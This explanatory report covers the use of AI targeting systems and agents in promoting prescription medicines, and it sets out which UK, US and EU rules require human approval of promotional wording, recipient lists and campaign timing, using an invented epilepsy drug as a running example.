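# Human approval of AI decisions in the promotion of medicines: targeting health professionals and launching campaigns

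## How medicines are promoted and what AI now decides

Pharmaceutical promotion is the work drug companies do to persuade people to prescribe, supply or recommend their medicines. For prescription drugs, the audience is mainly health professionals (HCPs), such as doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Most countries forbid companies to advertise prescription drugs to the general public. The United States and New Zealand are the best-known exceptions, but even there patients need a prescription to get the drug.

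Companies traditionally promote medicines through sales representatives, who visit doctors at work, present the company's material and answer questions. Companies also send emails, run websites for health professionals, hold meetings, and pay publishers, such as medical journals and news sites for doctors, to carry their advertisements. Representatives record their visits in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of the professionals a company deals with and its interactions with each. Much of the AI now sold for this work runs inside the CRM or uses its data.

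Governments regulate the promotion of medicines because the person who chooses the drug is not the person who takes it, and often neither of them pays for it. The patient cannot check what a company's representative told the doctor. Regulators also approve a medicine only for stated uses, based on evidence from particular kinds of patient. Promoting it for other uses, known as off-label promotion, can lead doctors to prescribe it to patients in whom nobody has shown that it works or is safe. Companies therefore put promotional material through medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review before they use it.

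People used to make nearly all the choices in this work. A next-best-action system now recommends the message, channel and time for the next contact with each health professional. An AI agent can also plan and carry out steps through other software, such as choosing who receives an email and sending it.

### One campaign, from data to doctor

Take an invented epilepsy tablet, Tamrivex. The regulator has approved it for adults with focal seizures, and only alongside another epilepsy medicine.

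The company first scores the doctors. An analyst once did this in a spreadsheet, largely by ranking neurologists by how much epilepsy medicine they prescribed. More data has since become available. IQVIA, which sells data and software to drug makers, lists customer profiles, prescribing data, engagement history, formulary status (whether an insurer or hospital covers the drug), scientific activity and digital signals, all stored in different places, in *Embracing intelligence to meet new field engagement challenges*. A next-best-action system uses such data to predict how each doctor will respond. An agent can produce the ranking on request. Sanofi's "Concierge for Field" identifies high-priority physicians by specialty and prescribing history, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Sanofi launches AI-powered agent for sales representatives* (2026).

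The company then turns the scores into a target list of HCPs to contact and a call plan, which specifies which representative visits whom and how often. Sales managers used to set both for months at a time, and representatives added or removed names they knew. A next-best-action system reorders the list as new data arrive. *2026 the year AI's role in pharma shifts from analysis to action*, a sponsored article in PharmaVoice, describes an AI agent that uses drive times, account value and territory workloads to set the size and distribution of a sales force.

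The next decision is which message to give the doctor. Representatives used to choose from a handful written by the brand team, sometimes in the waiting room. *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (2021), a paper that is not about medicines, describes the general method by which software makes this choice. From past cases, the system learns a function *r*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, where *s* is what the company knows about a doctor at a given moment. It then recommends the *k* possible actions with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the system predicts that a neurologist has a 6% chance of responding to a visit about seizure frequency, a 9% chance of responding to an email about dosing and a 3% chance of responding to a webinar invitation. With *k* = 1, it recommends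 the email.

The reward is whatever the company has decided to count, such as clicks, accepted visits or prescriptions. It does not measure whether the message suits that doctor's patients unless someone builds that in. The system can only recommend messages from its list of candidates, so a reviewer who has approved every candidate has at least seen every text. An agent that writes its own emails is not limited to such a list. Daily Excelsior's *Driving Field Force Excellence in Pharma with Agentic AI*, which promotes an analytics vendor, describes the usual safeguard, in which representatives approve agent-drafted emails before they are sent.

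MLR reviewers compare the Tamrivex material with the approved product information and the cited studies. Agents can help at this stage, unlike next-best-action systems. Veeva (2025), which supplies CRM software and the systems companies use to store and review promotional material, describes two such agents. Its Quick Check Agent scans a draft against editorial, brand, market, channel and compliance guidelines before the reviewers get it. Its Content Agent summarises the document and answers questions about it during review. People still approve the material, though a marketing director at Moderna, an early user, said in Veeva's announcement that "parts of MLR could become nearly touch-free".

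A campaign used to launch all at once. A campaign manager loaded the list into an email tool, booked the advertising space and pressed send, and the representatives began their visits. pharmaphorum's *Harnessing AI to transform end-to-end customer engagement for pharma and biotech* describes a more spread-out process, in which AI-driven profiles predict which channel, publisher, format and type of message will work on each health professional, and the material goes out in individual sequences. A thousand neurologists could each get the Tamrivex material in a different order, and an agent with access to the email system can start each sequence itself.

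AI has also changed how representatives record their visits. Deloitte's *Can AI help biopharma sales reps become more effective* describes a representative called Kevin, who does most of his research in the parking lot just before a meeting, then afterwards fills out forms and decides which details are worth logging. Veeva's Voice Agent takes dictated notes, and its Free Text Agent flags possible problems in what the representative has written. *Inside Eli Lilly's Global CRM Partnership With Veeva* (Robinson, 2026) explains that a newer product, the Agentic Call Report, generates the record of the visit automatically. If that record is used to calculate the next round of scores, a mistake in it can change whom the company contacts.

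The last step is adjusting the campaign. Brand teams used to wait months for results and then revise the plan at a meeting. According to the pharmaphorum account, machine-learning models change the channels and publishers while the campaign runs. This is faster, but it removes the meeting, which was the only time someone had to review the whole plan again.

### Three decisions: what is said, who is contacted, when and where it goes out

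A campaign like this contains three decisions that can go wrong independently, and approval of one does not amount to approval of the others.

**What is said** covers the claims, the warnings and the wording. Suppose an agent shortens the Tamrivex email to fit a phone screen and drops the phrase "alongside another epilepsy medicine". A neurologist reads the email and takes a patient off an older drug, and the patient's seizures return.

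**Who is contacted** covers the target list, the call plan and the recipients of each message. Suppose a company is promoting an epilepsy drug for adults, and its model scores doctors by how much epilepsy medicine they prescribe. Paediatric neurologists prescribe a lot of it, so they rise to the top of the list. Everything the company sends them is accurate, but it is promoting the drug to doctors whose patients are children, and some of those children may be given it.

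**When and where it goes out** covers the date, channel, country and page on which an advertisement appears. Suppose a week after launch the regulator adds a warning about liver damage and the company withdraws its promotional email. An AI agent has already queued the old version for two hundred neurologists and sends it the next morning. The text was correct when reviewers approved it and the recipients were the right ones, but a doctor who relies on it will not order liver tests.

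The rules require human approval much more explicitly for the wording of promotional material than for the choice of who receives it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when an action waits for their approval, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. A system with someone on the loop therefore keeps acting when that person is away. One campaign can contain both arrangements. The Tamrivex reviewers are in the loop for the text of the email, while the campaign manager, who watches a dashboard as software picks the recipients, is only on the loop for that choice.

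Vendors use the terms loosely. On an earnings call in August 2026, an analyst asked how the human-in-the-loop requirement would change for Falcon, a line of agents that Veeva sells as "agentic labor". Peter Gassner, the chief executive, replied that Falcon provides for a human in the loop because "you can see the outcome of what the agent did" (Veeva, 2026, transcript). Someone who can see the outcome is at most on the loop. A company buying such a product needs to check whether a person first sees the action while it is still pending.

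### What drug companies use in late 2026

Most published information about these products comes from the firms that sell them, so the wording needs careful reading. A drug company that has "selected" or "committed to" a platform has chosen a supplier. One that is "live" has staff using the platform, possibly with every AI feature switched off.

Veeva has the larger documented base. In a statement that Robinson quotes, Gassner said that more than 180 customers were live on Veeva's current product, Vault CRM, in over 100 countries. By December 3, 2026, 14 of the 20 largest drug companies had committed to it, and all 20 had chosen a CRM, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Veeva Systems* (2026). There is less evidence that customers use the AI. On the August call, Paul Shawah, who runs strategy at Veeva, said that one unnamed top-20 customer had turned on AI in the CRM for its entire field force.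 He called this a big milestone, which suggests that it was not yet normal. Eli Lilly is rolling out Vault CRM worldwide, but Robinson presents the Agentic Call Report as a selling point of the platform and does not report that Lilly's representatives use it. The five agents that Veeva released in December 2025 prepare, check or record, and none of them sends anything to a doctor.

Salesforce, the main rival, sells Agentforce Life Sciences. In a mid-2026 newsletter, Salesforce counted more than 140 customers and listed AstraZeneca, Novartis, Pfizer, Takeda and AbbVie among the companies that had "selected" the product. That is a safer description than the one in its May 2026 announcement, which called the same five early adopters "using" it. Buntz (2026), in *Novartis picks Salesforce's Agentforce as pharma bets big on AI agents*, reported that the rollout at Novartis would take five years.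 AstraZeneca's plans are the most relevant to approval because they include next-best-action recommendations for field teams and automated campaigns across several digital channels, but these were still plans when Salesforce announced the deal.

Shawah also told analysts that most customers of Salesforce, a competitor, were not live at all. At least one customer contradicts him. Hansa Biopharma reports in the Salesforce newsletter that it went live in six weeks, although its own statement places the agents in the future, as something the company is "building towards". Shawah's account is consistent with an earlier R&D World interview, in which Salesforce executive Defesche said that the agents most often in production dealt with patient engagement, such as checking insurance benefits. For commercial teams, the AI condensed account activity into an audio briefing and generated an engagement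 plan for the representative.

Sanofi is the clearest example of a named drug company using an AI agent to choose which doctors to visit. It presented the agent, Concierge for Field, on June 2, 2026, for its sales representatives worldwide. Parameter reports that the agent picks a physician, summarises past interactions with that physician and emails the representative a finished plan. The representative can still decide not to make the visit.

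The nearest thing to AI agents running a whole campaign is a set of marketing agents that EVERSANA, which provides commercial services to drug companies, built with Google. In August 2026 EVERSANA named the Danish company Lundbeck as a client for marketing, medical communications, market access and media operations. *Lundbeck taps EVERSANA's AI Agency for commercialisation* (2026), published by pharmaphorum, which EVERSANA owns, describes work that Lundbeck is about to scale up and gives no results. In pharmaphorum's *Agents of change*, EVERSANA's chief digital officer, Scott Snyder, sets a target of four agent tasks for every human one, with agents working in parallel on campaign strategy, content, review and dissemination under a human lead. The article warns that without the right oversight this could mean four times the errors.

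According to IQVIA (2026), agents are not yet the norm in pharma, and much of today's AI still takes the form of assistants that analyse data, draft content or answer questions. IQVIA has an interest in selling agents, which makes this admission somewhat more credible. Its performance claims are harder to use. The same document claims that field agents cut preparation for a visit "from hours to minutes", while Roy (2026), in *Advancing Commercial Analytics in Pharma with Agentic AI*, also from IQVIA, reports a 27% reduction in preparation and follow-up time. Roy also reports 97% factual accuracy for the firm's data analytics agents, on the firm's own tests. If that figure is the share of answers without a factual error, about 300 in every 10,000 answers contain one.

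Many representatives do not act on the recommendations they already get. Future Pharma EU's *AI in European Pharma* (2026) describes widespread pilots, inconsistent measurable impact and sceptical field teams. Pharmaphorum's *From fragmented to focused* adds that next-best-action recommendations may overwhelm users or get buried among CRM notifications. Vendors treat this inaction as an adoption problem. It has also kept some bad recommendations from reaching doctors, a crude safeguard that is lost when an AI agent sends the email itself.

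Some vendors want to go further. *The AI concierge* (Everson, 2026) describes the future that Veeva's "Agentic Commercial" model points to, in which an AI would talk with doctors at any hour and through any channel, remember the full customer history and write new content for each question. It would hand the conversation to a human expert when the case called for clinical judgement or empathy. Staff would become "system pilots" who supervise and tune the system, so they would be on the loop for text that no reviewer had seen before the doctor read it.

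## Approving what is said: the rules on promotional material

An AI concierge of the kind Everson describes would write a new answer for each doctor, and nobody at the company would read it first. Using one to promote a medicine in the UK would almost certainly break the industry's code of practice, which requires a doctor or pharmacist to approve promotional material before it goes out. The US rules prohibit false and misleading promotion but leave each company to decide who checks for it.

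### The UK certificate

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) administers the code of practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade body. Under Clause 8.1 of the PMCPA's *2024 ABPI Code* (2024), a company must not issue promotional material until one person has certified its final form on the company's behalf. This person, the signatory, must be a registered medical practitioner or a pharmacist registered in the UK. A UK-registered dentist can certify material for a product that only dentists use. The signatory cannot be the person responsible for developing or drawing up the material.

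"Final form" means a form that nobody will change afterwards. For the Tamrivex email, a brand manager writes the text, colleagues from the medical, legal and regulatory departments comment, an agency lays it out, and a pharmacist opens the finished version and certifies it. If an AI agent then shortens the subject line to get more clicks, the company needs a new certificate, even if the change is harmless, because doctors would no longer be getting the email that the pharmacist certified.

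The PMCPA takes the phrase quite literally. A signatory may certify the electronic version of a leaflet with a validated electronic signature, but before the company uses the printed copies, a qualified person must examine one and sign that it matches. A proofreader can do this check. An email that looks different on a phone and on a desktop screen raises a similar problem, so it is sensible to show the signatory both versions.

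The clause bans people from certifying their own work but does not mention AI. If a company doctor tells an agent what email to write and the agent writes it, the doctor is best regarded as the person who drew it up, because the clause concerns the person *responsible* for developing the material. Someone else should therefore certify it. Otherwise a company could comply using only one employee and a piece of software, and no second person would read the material.

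Under Clause 8.4, companies must give the names and qualifications of their signatories in advance to the PMCPA and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator. When choosing signatories, companies should consider each candidate's product knowledge, experience, length of service and seniority, according to the Code's supplementary information, which explains how to apply each clause. Signatories must also know the Code in detail.

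Under Clause 8.5, the signatory certifies two things. The first is that they have examined the finished material. The second is that, "in their belief", it follows the Code and the advertising regulations, does not conflict with the marketing authorisation or the summary of product characteristics (the medicine's official description for health professionals), and gives a fair and truthful account of the medicine.

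These tests catch different mistakes. The Tamrivex email that drops the phrase "alongside another epilepsy medicine" is inconsistent with the product information. Another email might keep the phrase but claim that Tamrivex halves the risk of injury during a seizure, without mentioning that the risk falls from 2% to 1%. The product information may well support that claim, but the email still breaks the Code, because companies must never give a relative risk without the absolute risk. A signatory who only compares the email with the product information would miss this.

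The words "in their belief" allow for honest mistakes. But the certificate also records that the signatory examined the material, so anyone who signs without opening the email has made a false statement, even if the email has nothing wrong with it. Rubber-stamping is therefore a breach in itself, but it is hard to detect from outside because the signature looks the same whether or not the signatory read the material.

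A signatory must recertify material at least every two years while it is still in use. This gives little protection against sudden changes. In the earlier example, the regulator added a warning about liver damage one week after launch, when the certificate still had almost two years to run. Companies need another way to find and withdraw material when the product information changes.

Clause 8.1 also covers some material that doctors never see, including "relevant representatives' briefing materials". A traditional briefing document goes to the whole sales force, and one signatory certifies it. AI agents now write something similar for each visit. Sanofi's Concierge for Field emails the representative a finished plan, and Veeva's Pre-call Agent suggests actions before a call. It is unclear under the Code whether such a plan counts as briefing material. A plan that only lists the doctor's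 specialty and the date of the last visit probably does not. But if the plan includes claims for the representative to make about the medicine, it serves the same purpose as a briefing document, and a company would be taking a risk by treating it as anything else.

Some non-promotional material, including disease education for the public and items for patient support, also needs a certificate under Clause 8.3. Most other material that a company issues, such as press releases and written answers to unsolicited enquiries from the public, does not need a certificate, but a signatory or another appropriately qualified person should examine it. So a company cannot avoid human review in the UK simply by classing an AI agent's answers as information.

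Some companies have broken the certification rule. PMCPA's *Clause 8*, a web page with the text of the clause, lists twelve recent cases under Clause 8.1. Nine include a breach of that clause, though one of these findings comes from an interim report. The PMCPA deals with complaints and voluntary admissions, so these cases cannot show how common breaches are.

### Content that changes form

A website can combine parts differently for different readers, so that one doctor sees a paragraph on dosing and another sees a graph of seizure rates. The PMCPA does not require signatories to certify every possible combination of such dynamic content. But the content must meet the requirements of the Code as a standalone item, and the company must consider the context in which it appears.

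Suppose one block on the Tamrivex site states that the tablet reduces seizures, and a second explains that patients must take it with another epilepsy medicine. If the first block gets more clicks, a next-best-action system may show it alone. The first block therefore has to state this requirement too. Under the Code, claims must be accurate on their own, so companies usually cannot fix the omission with a footnote.

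This concession makes it fairly easy to combine certification with a next-best-action system, which only picks from a fixed list. It helps much less with an agent that writes new text, because a rule about combinations seems unlikely to cover a sentence that did not exist when the signatory examined the content.

Anything like Everson's concierge would also be hard to certify. When a signatory certifies promotional material on an interactive system, the company must have a written transcript of it, including any graphs and tables, or an electronic copy that nobody can alter. A company can supply neither for a conversation that has not happened yet. It could write and certify a set of answers in advance, but the AI could then only choose among them and not write its own.

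### The PMCPA's position on AI

The PMCPA (2025) has answered a question about using AI to help review promotional material. It did not object to such help, but after citing Clause 8.1, it wrote that requirements like this "cannot be fulfilled solely by the use of AI".

The word "solely" leaves room for AI to draft, compare and flag, but it does not specify how much of the examination a signatory may hand over. Clause 8.5 is a better guide. It requires signatories to certify that they have examined the final form, so reading only an AI-written summary of an email is not enough. A signatory who reads the whole email and uses AI to find the passage in a cited study that supports a claim seems to be well within the rule, provided they then read the passage.

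The PMCPA also expects companies to carry out a tailored risk assessment and set up suitable governance for AI. If AI is relevant to a complaint, the PMCPA Panel that rules on the case may take these arrangements into account. A company should therefore be able to show how its reviewers used AI as well as who signed. Using AI does not reduce the company's responsibility for the result.

### The United States

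The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets most promotional material at about the same time as doctors do. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 314.81, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Other postmarketing reports*, a company must submit specimens of its mailings and advertisements when it first sends or publishes them, with Form FDA 2253 as a covering document and the medicine's current professional labelling. The company does not wait for an answer before going ahead. *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP), explains that companies need approval in advance only in rare instances, for example when the FDA requires it as part of a compliance action.

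A company that wants an opinion earlier can ask for one. For the core materials of a launch, OPDP first takes five business days to check that the submission is complete and that the company has identified the source of each claim. It then aims to respond within 45 calendar days, not counting time spent consulting experts elsewhere in the FDA. It gives other launch material lower priority. This process suits a brand team that plans a few central pieces months ahead, but it is too slow for an email that an AI agent writes for use the same day.

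The rules are stricter for medicines with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit while the company gathers more. While the FDA is still reviewing such a medicine, the company normally has to submit all the promotional material it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval, according to FDA's *Submitting Biologics Advertising Promotional Labeling*. After those 120 days, it must submit new material at least 30 days before first use. Submitting material is still not a request for permission, but it gives the FDA time to object. An AI agent that sends a promotional email within a minute of writing it cannot comply with this rule.

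Neither the regulation on Form 2253 nor the FDA's answers name anyone inside the company who must approve the material. Approval happens through MLR review, which is chiefly company practice. The company decides who takes part, what they must look at and whether authors may approve their own work. It could also let software approve some pieces without breaking the submission rule, provided the pieces were accurate and the company submitted them on time.

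Companies review their material anyway, because they are responsible for its content. An advertisement must not be false or misleading or leave out material facts, and it must balance the medicine's effectiveness against its risks. Layout counts too, and the FDA gives the example of the words "benefits" and "disadvantages" printed in the same size, but in colours that make the first much easier to notice. A reviewer who approves plain text before an agent designs the page cannot catch this, so US reviewers also have good reason to insist on seeing the final form, though no clause requires it.

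The FDA issued over 200 enforcement letters about drug advertising and promotion in 2025, the most in nearly 25 years, according to Abhi Basu in pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* (2026). Of these, 74 went to drug and biologics manufacturers. The agency also announced that it was using AI to search for violations. Enforcement gives companies a strong reason to check their material, but a letter arrives after doctors have read the claim.

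Agents that write a separate email for each doctor create a difficulty with Form 2253. The regulation applies to mailing pieces and any other advertising a company devises to promote the drug. If a thousand neurologists get a thousand different texts, there is a good argument that each is a new piece and that the company must send the FDA a specimen of each. Lawyers may find a way to treat them as variants of one piece. A company should settle how to classify the emails before it lets the agent write them, because the duty to submit arises at first use.

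### The European Union

Under Article 98 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a company that holds a marketing authorisation must set up a scientific service, a department in charge of information about its medicines. The company must ensure that its advertising complies with the directive. It must also keep a sample of every advertisement available for the authorities, or send them one, with a statement of the advertisement's intended audience, how it was distributed and when it was first distributed.

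Article 98 makes the company responsible for ensuring that its advertising follows the rules but largely leaves the method open, much like the US approach. It does not require anyone to sign a certificate before material is used, or specify that a doctor or pharmacist should make the decision. A company could meet it by having three specialists read every page, or try to meet it with an automated check and a sample file. The second approach would be a breach only if the advertising broke the rules or national law required more.

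InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026) records that a new directive, Directive 2026/2649, published on December 3, 2026, repeals this one. The new directive enters into force on December 23, but most of the reform will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The scientific service is likely to remain. A compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) kept it in nearly the same words and extended it to not-for-profit organisations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *EU Pharma Package* (2026), described the proposed changes to the advertising rules as refining the existing framework.

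Under the ABPI Code, a company in the UK that promotes a medicine in France must comply with both the UK and French codes, even if no UK doctor is involved. A company that runs an AI agent from London therefore cannot avoid certification by having it write only to doctors in Paris. A French company that promotes a medicine in the UK must also comply with the ABPI Code. If two codes conflict, the more restrictive requirement generally applies.

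### The Purolea letter

In April 2026 the FDA told a drug company that a person must approve what an AI agent produces. The company, Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), inspectors visited in October 2025 and found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for microbes. It also told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make a drug and what it should contain.

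The FDA wrote that a company that uses AI to help create such documents must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It cited Purolea's failure to do so as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). The inspectors had also found that Purolea distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, that is, showing that it reliably yields the intended product. Purolea replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never told it.

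Purolea had stopped making drugs by then. The FDA wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI, any output or recommendation from an agent "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. The quality unit oversees manufacturing and must approve or reject specifications and procedures.

The FDA based the requirement in that sentence on three provisions of manufacturing law, so it is not a general rule for AI in drug companies. Section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act concerns drugs made in ways that do not conform to good manufacturing practice, 21 CFR 211.22 sets out the duties of the quality unit, and 21 CFR 211.100 covers production and process controls. None of them applies to an email that promotes Tamrivex to a neurologist. In addition, a warning letter sets out the FDA's view of one company's violations and does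 not create a new rule for others.

Some descriptions of the letter as a first also need qualifying. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the FDA had never before cited a manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

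A US company could still use the arrangement in its MLR review. The person who clears the agent's work would have authority to reject it, and would belong to a department that does not depend on the campaign going out on time. Even if every document Purolea's agent wrote was accurate, the company still skipped a required step. Someone who reviews an AI-written email therefore has to look for missing warnings as well as wrong claims, and cannot rely on the same agent to list what the email should contain.

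### Where AI pre-checks fit

AI can do part of the checking without making the decision. Veeva built its Quick Check Agent and Content Agent into PromoMats, its review system. An author corrects whatever the Quick Check Agent flags, and the draft then goes to the medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) reviewers, who can ask the Content Agent questions. The reviewers approve the draft, reject it or ask for changes. In the UK, a signatory then examines and certifies the final version.

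The rules do not prevent software from checking material before the reviewers do, since people still decide whether to approve it. A pharmacist should not have to spend time on an old logo or a missing reference number if software can find it first.

Moderna was the first company to go live with these agents, according to pharmaphorum. Its marketing director spoke only of parts of MLR becoming nearly touch-free, but Veeva's customer story, *Moderna*, applies "touch-free" to the whole review process. A newer Veeva product, Falcon MLR, automates content reviews. Veeva's *AI for PromoMats* gives its target as a 70% reduction in manual labour within five years.

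If "touch-free" means that no person examines the finished piece, the process could still comply with the US submission rule but not with Clause 8.1 in the UK. A company that wants one process worldwide has to keep the human step everywhere or add it back for the UK. The 70% target is less of a problem in principle, because software could save that much labour by looking up references and comparing versions, without reducing the signatory's reading time. But a company could also meet the target by giving the signatory three minutes for a document that used to take ten, which would put the examination at risk. A figure for labour saved does not show which method the company used.

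Veeva states that its agents work within "established user access controls", which should keep an agent from opening documents that its user may not open. An agent might still be able to approve material if its user has the right to approve, so a company should withhold that right from every agent and require the signatory to sign in person.

Basu, who founded a platform for managing approved wording, argues that pre-checks come too late to solve the main problem. Basu says companies keep approved claims in shared drives and old email threads, so authors and AI agents work from wording that may be out of date. A language model also introduces what Basu calls semantic drift, in which it rewrites a claim to read well but slightly changes the meaning, perhaps with one stronger adjective. Basu proposes storing each approved claim with its evidence, permitted audience and known misstatements,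 and comparing drafts with that store using fixed rules that always give the same answer.

The diagnosis is plausible, although it is also an argument for the product. Fixed rules are easy to audit, but they too can miss misleading claims. Suppose the approved claim is that Tamrivex reduced seizure frequency when taken with another epilepsy medicine. A rule can catch "eliminates seizures" if someone has listed that phrase, but it may let through an unlisted one such as "helped patients take back control". A company could reject everything except the exact approved wording, but then the agent would have very little left to write. A language model might flag the vaguer phrase, though perhaps not every time. Using both kinds of check makes sense, but the company still needs a reviewer who knows what the trial showed.

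Basu expects reviewers to move from finding problems to validating the system's findings, and cites a focus group of leaders from ten biopharma companies who projected that AI would drive 38% of the MLR process by 2028. The risk is that a signatory will check only the passages the software flags, although a UK certificate covers the whole document.

The table sets out who must approve each kind of material, and when.

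| Jurisdiction | Material | Who must approve | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Promotional material, including relevant briefing material for representatives | One registered doctor or UK-registered pharmacist who was not responsible for developing it (or a UK-registered dentist, for dental products only) | Before issue, in final form; again at least every two years while in use |
| UK | Disease education for the public, patient support items and the other material in Clause 8.3 | A signatory, in a similar manner | Before use |
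| UK | Most other company material, such as press releases | A signatory or another appropriately qualified person examines it; no certificate | Before issue, by implication |
| US | Most promotion of prescription drugs | Nobody named; MLR review is company practice | No deadline for internal approval; the company submits the material to the FDA at first use, with Form FDA 2253 |
| US | Promotion of medicines with accelerated approval | Nobody named inside the company; the FDA gets the material in advance | Submission during the FDA's review of the medicine for the first 120 days after approval, then at least 30 days before first use |
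| EU | All advertising of medicines | No individual named; the company must have a scientific service and ensure that its advertising complies | No time set in Article 98; samples must be available to the authorities |

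## Approving who is contacted: target lists and call plans

A certificate on a promotional email covers the email but not the list of doctors who will receive it. Software now chooses many of the names on such lists, and the general rules on promotion in the UK, the US and the EU do not assign approval of the list to anyone.

### How a targeting model scores doctors

A targeting model scores each doctor by how much the company can expect to gain from contacting them, and doctors who score above a chosen cutoff go on the target list.

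Four kinds of data usually go into the score. Prescribing volume is the number of relevant prescriptions a doctor writes. Specialty is the doctor's branch of medicine, as recorded in a database. Patient signals are test results, insurance claims and other data suggesting that the doctor has a patient who could take the drug. Past response is how often the doctor has opened emails, accepted visits or prescribed the drug afterwards.

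A simple model puts each of these on a scale from 0 to 100 and adds them up with fixed weights:

score = 0.4 × volume + 0.3 × specialty + 0.2 × patient signals + 0.1 × past response

Here are three invented doctors, scored for Tamrivex, which the regulator has approved only for adults.

| Doctor | Volume | Specialty | Patient signals | Past response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric neurologist | 95 | 100 | 60 | 70 | 87 |
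| Adult neurologist | 60 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 68 |
| General practitioner | 10 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

The paediatric neurologist comes first because the database lists both specialists under "neurology" and the formula does not include their patients' ages. Machine-learning models replace the fixed weights with a function fitted to past sales. This function is harder to read and can make the mistake worse. If some paediatric neurologists have already prescribed Tamrivex off-label, the sales data will show them as good customers, and the model will recommend more doctors like them.

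Another weakness of prescription volume is that the counts often come without the diagnosis. Doctors also prescribe epilepsy medicines for migraine, nerve pain and bipolar disorder, so psychiatrists and pain specialists can rank high on a target list for an epilepsy drug without treating anyone who has epilepsy.

When a model scores doctors by their past response to contact, it can make errors that never show up in the results. A doctor whom nobody has contacted has no record of responding, so the score stays low and nobody contacts that doctor next time either.

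Some models try to predict how many extra prescriptions a visit would cause. If a neurologist would write 30 prescriptions after a visit and 29 without one, the visit adds one. A colleague who would go from two to eight ranks higher, despite writing far fewer in total, because the visit adds six. This method makes more commercial sense, but it directs the sales force to the doctors who are easiest to persuade, so a mistake about whether their patients should have the drug does more harm.

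### When every message is fine and the list is not

Visiting a paediatric neurologist about a drug approved only for adults can be legal. Some of these doctors keep patients past their eighteenth birthday, so a company may have a good reason to inform them. But a call plan is a written record of where the company expected its sales to come from. If the plan schedules monthly visits to doctors whose patients are nearly all children, a US prosecutor can use it as evidence that the company intended off-label use, even if every leaflet was accurate.

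A list can also depend on patient data that the company had no right to use. Suppose a laboratory sells the Tamrivex team a weekly file of doctors who have ordered blood tests for epilepsy drugs, with each patient's age and sex but no names. In a small town, that may be enough to identify the patient. The email to the doctor doesn't mention the patient, so a reviewer who sees only the email cannot discover the problem.

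Some doctors have asked the company not to contact them. The company may have recorded such a request in its email tool while its targeting model draws on a separate database. An agent that rebuilds the target list from newly purchased data can easily put the doctor back on it, perhaps under a name with a middle initial that stops the two records from matching.

The number of contacts can be wrong too. Under the ABPI Code, representatives in the UK should not normally make more than three unsolicited visits a year to a doctor, on average. A next-best-action system that rewards accepted visits may recommend more than that unless someone builds in the limit.

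A missing name is harder to spot. If the campaign carries a new warning about liver damage, the general practitioners who renew Tamrivex prescriptions need it as much as the neurologists who start them. A model that ranks doctors by expected sales may leave out the general practitioners, and a reviewer who reads only the list will not notice.

### Who has to review the list

The ABPI Code allows companies to send promotional material only to groups of people who they can reasonably assume need it or are interested in it, and requires them to get a recipient's permission before sending promotional emails. But no signatory has to certify the target list. The EU duty to record each advertisement's intended audience does not require anyone to approve that audience, and the US submission rule concerns only the material.

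The clearest US texts on reviewing targets are settlements with individual companies. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) pursues fraud against Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes mainly for older and poorer Americans. It can exclude a company from these programmes, which would be a commercial disaster for most drug makers. In a corporate integrity agreement (CIA), a company accepts obligations and the OIG agrees not to seek its exclusion, according to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*. The OIG tailors each agreement to the case.

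Few companies have a corporate integrity agreement. The OIG does not seek one in every fraud settlement (HHS OIG, *Corporate Integrity Agreements*), and Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year In Review* counts only 15 new agreements in 2025 across all of health care. The agreements matter somewhat more than this number suggests because, although each binds only the company that signs it, the OIG has long used them to tell the rest of the industry what it expects (Arnold & Porter, *Inside OIG's New CIA Template*, 2026). A company without an agreement can still treat the call-plan clauses as good advice, since the OIG may one day investigate it.

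### How test results reached QOL Medical's sales force

QOL Medical sells Sucraid, a drug for congenital sucrase-isomaltase deficiency (CSID), a rare genetic condition. People with CSID have trouble digesting table sugar, which gives them diarrhoea, bloating and abdominal pain. Many people without CSID have the same symptoms. In November 2024 the company and its chief executive, Frederick Cooper, agreed to pay $47 million to settle allegations that they had caused false claims to federal health programmes by offering kickbacks. The account below comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pharmaceutical Company QOL Medical and CEO Agree to Pay $47M*. QOL and Cooper admitted some of the facts. The rest are allegations, and no court determined liability.

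From 2018, QOL gave health professionals free breath tests and asked them to pass the kits to patients with common stomach and bowel symptoms. It paid a laboratory to analyse the tests. The laboratory reported each result to QOL and to the professional who had ordered the test. QOL's copy left out the patient's name but included the patient's age, gender, symptoms and result, and the professional's name.

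Between 2018 and 2022, QOL passed this information to its sales representatives and instructed them to call on professionals whose patients had tested positive. It then tracked whether the representatives turned "positive" tests into Sucraid prescriptions.

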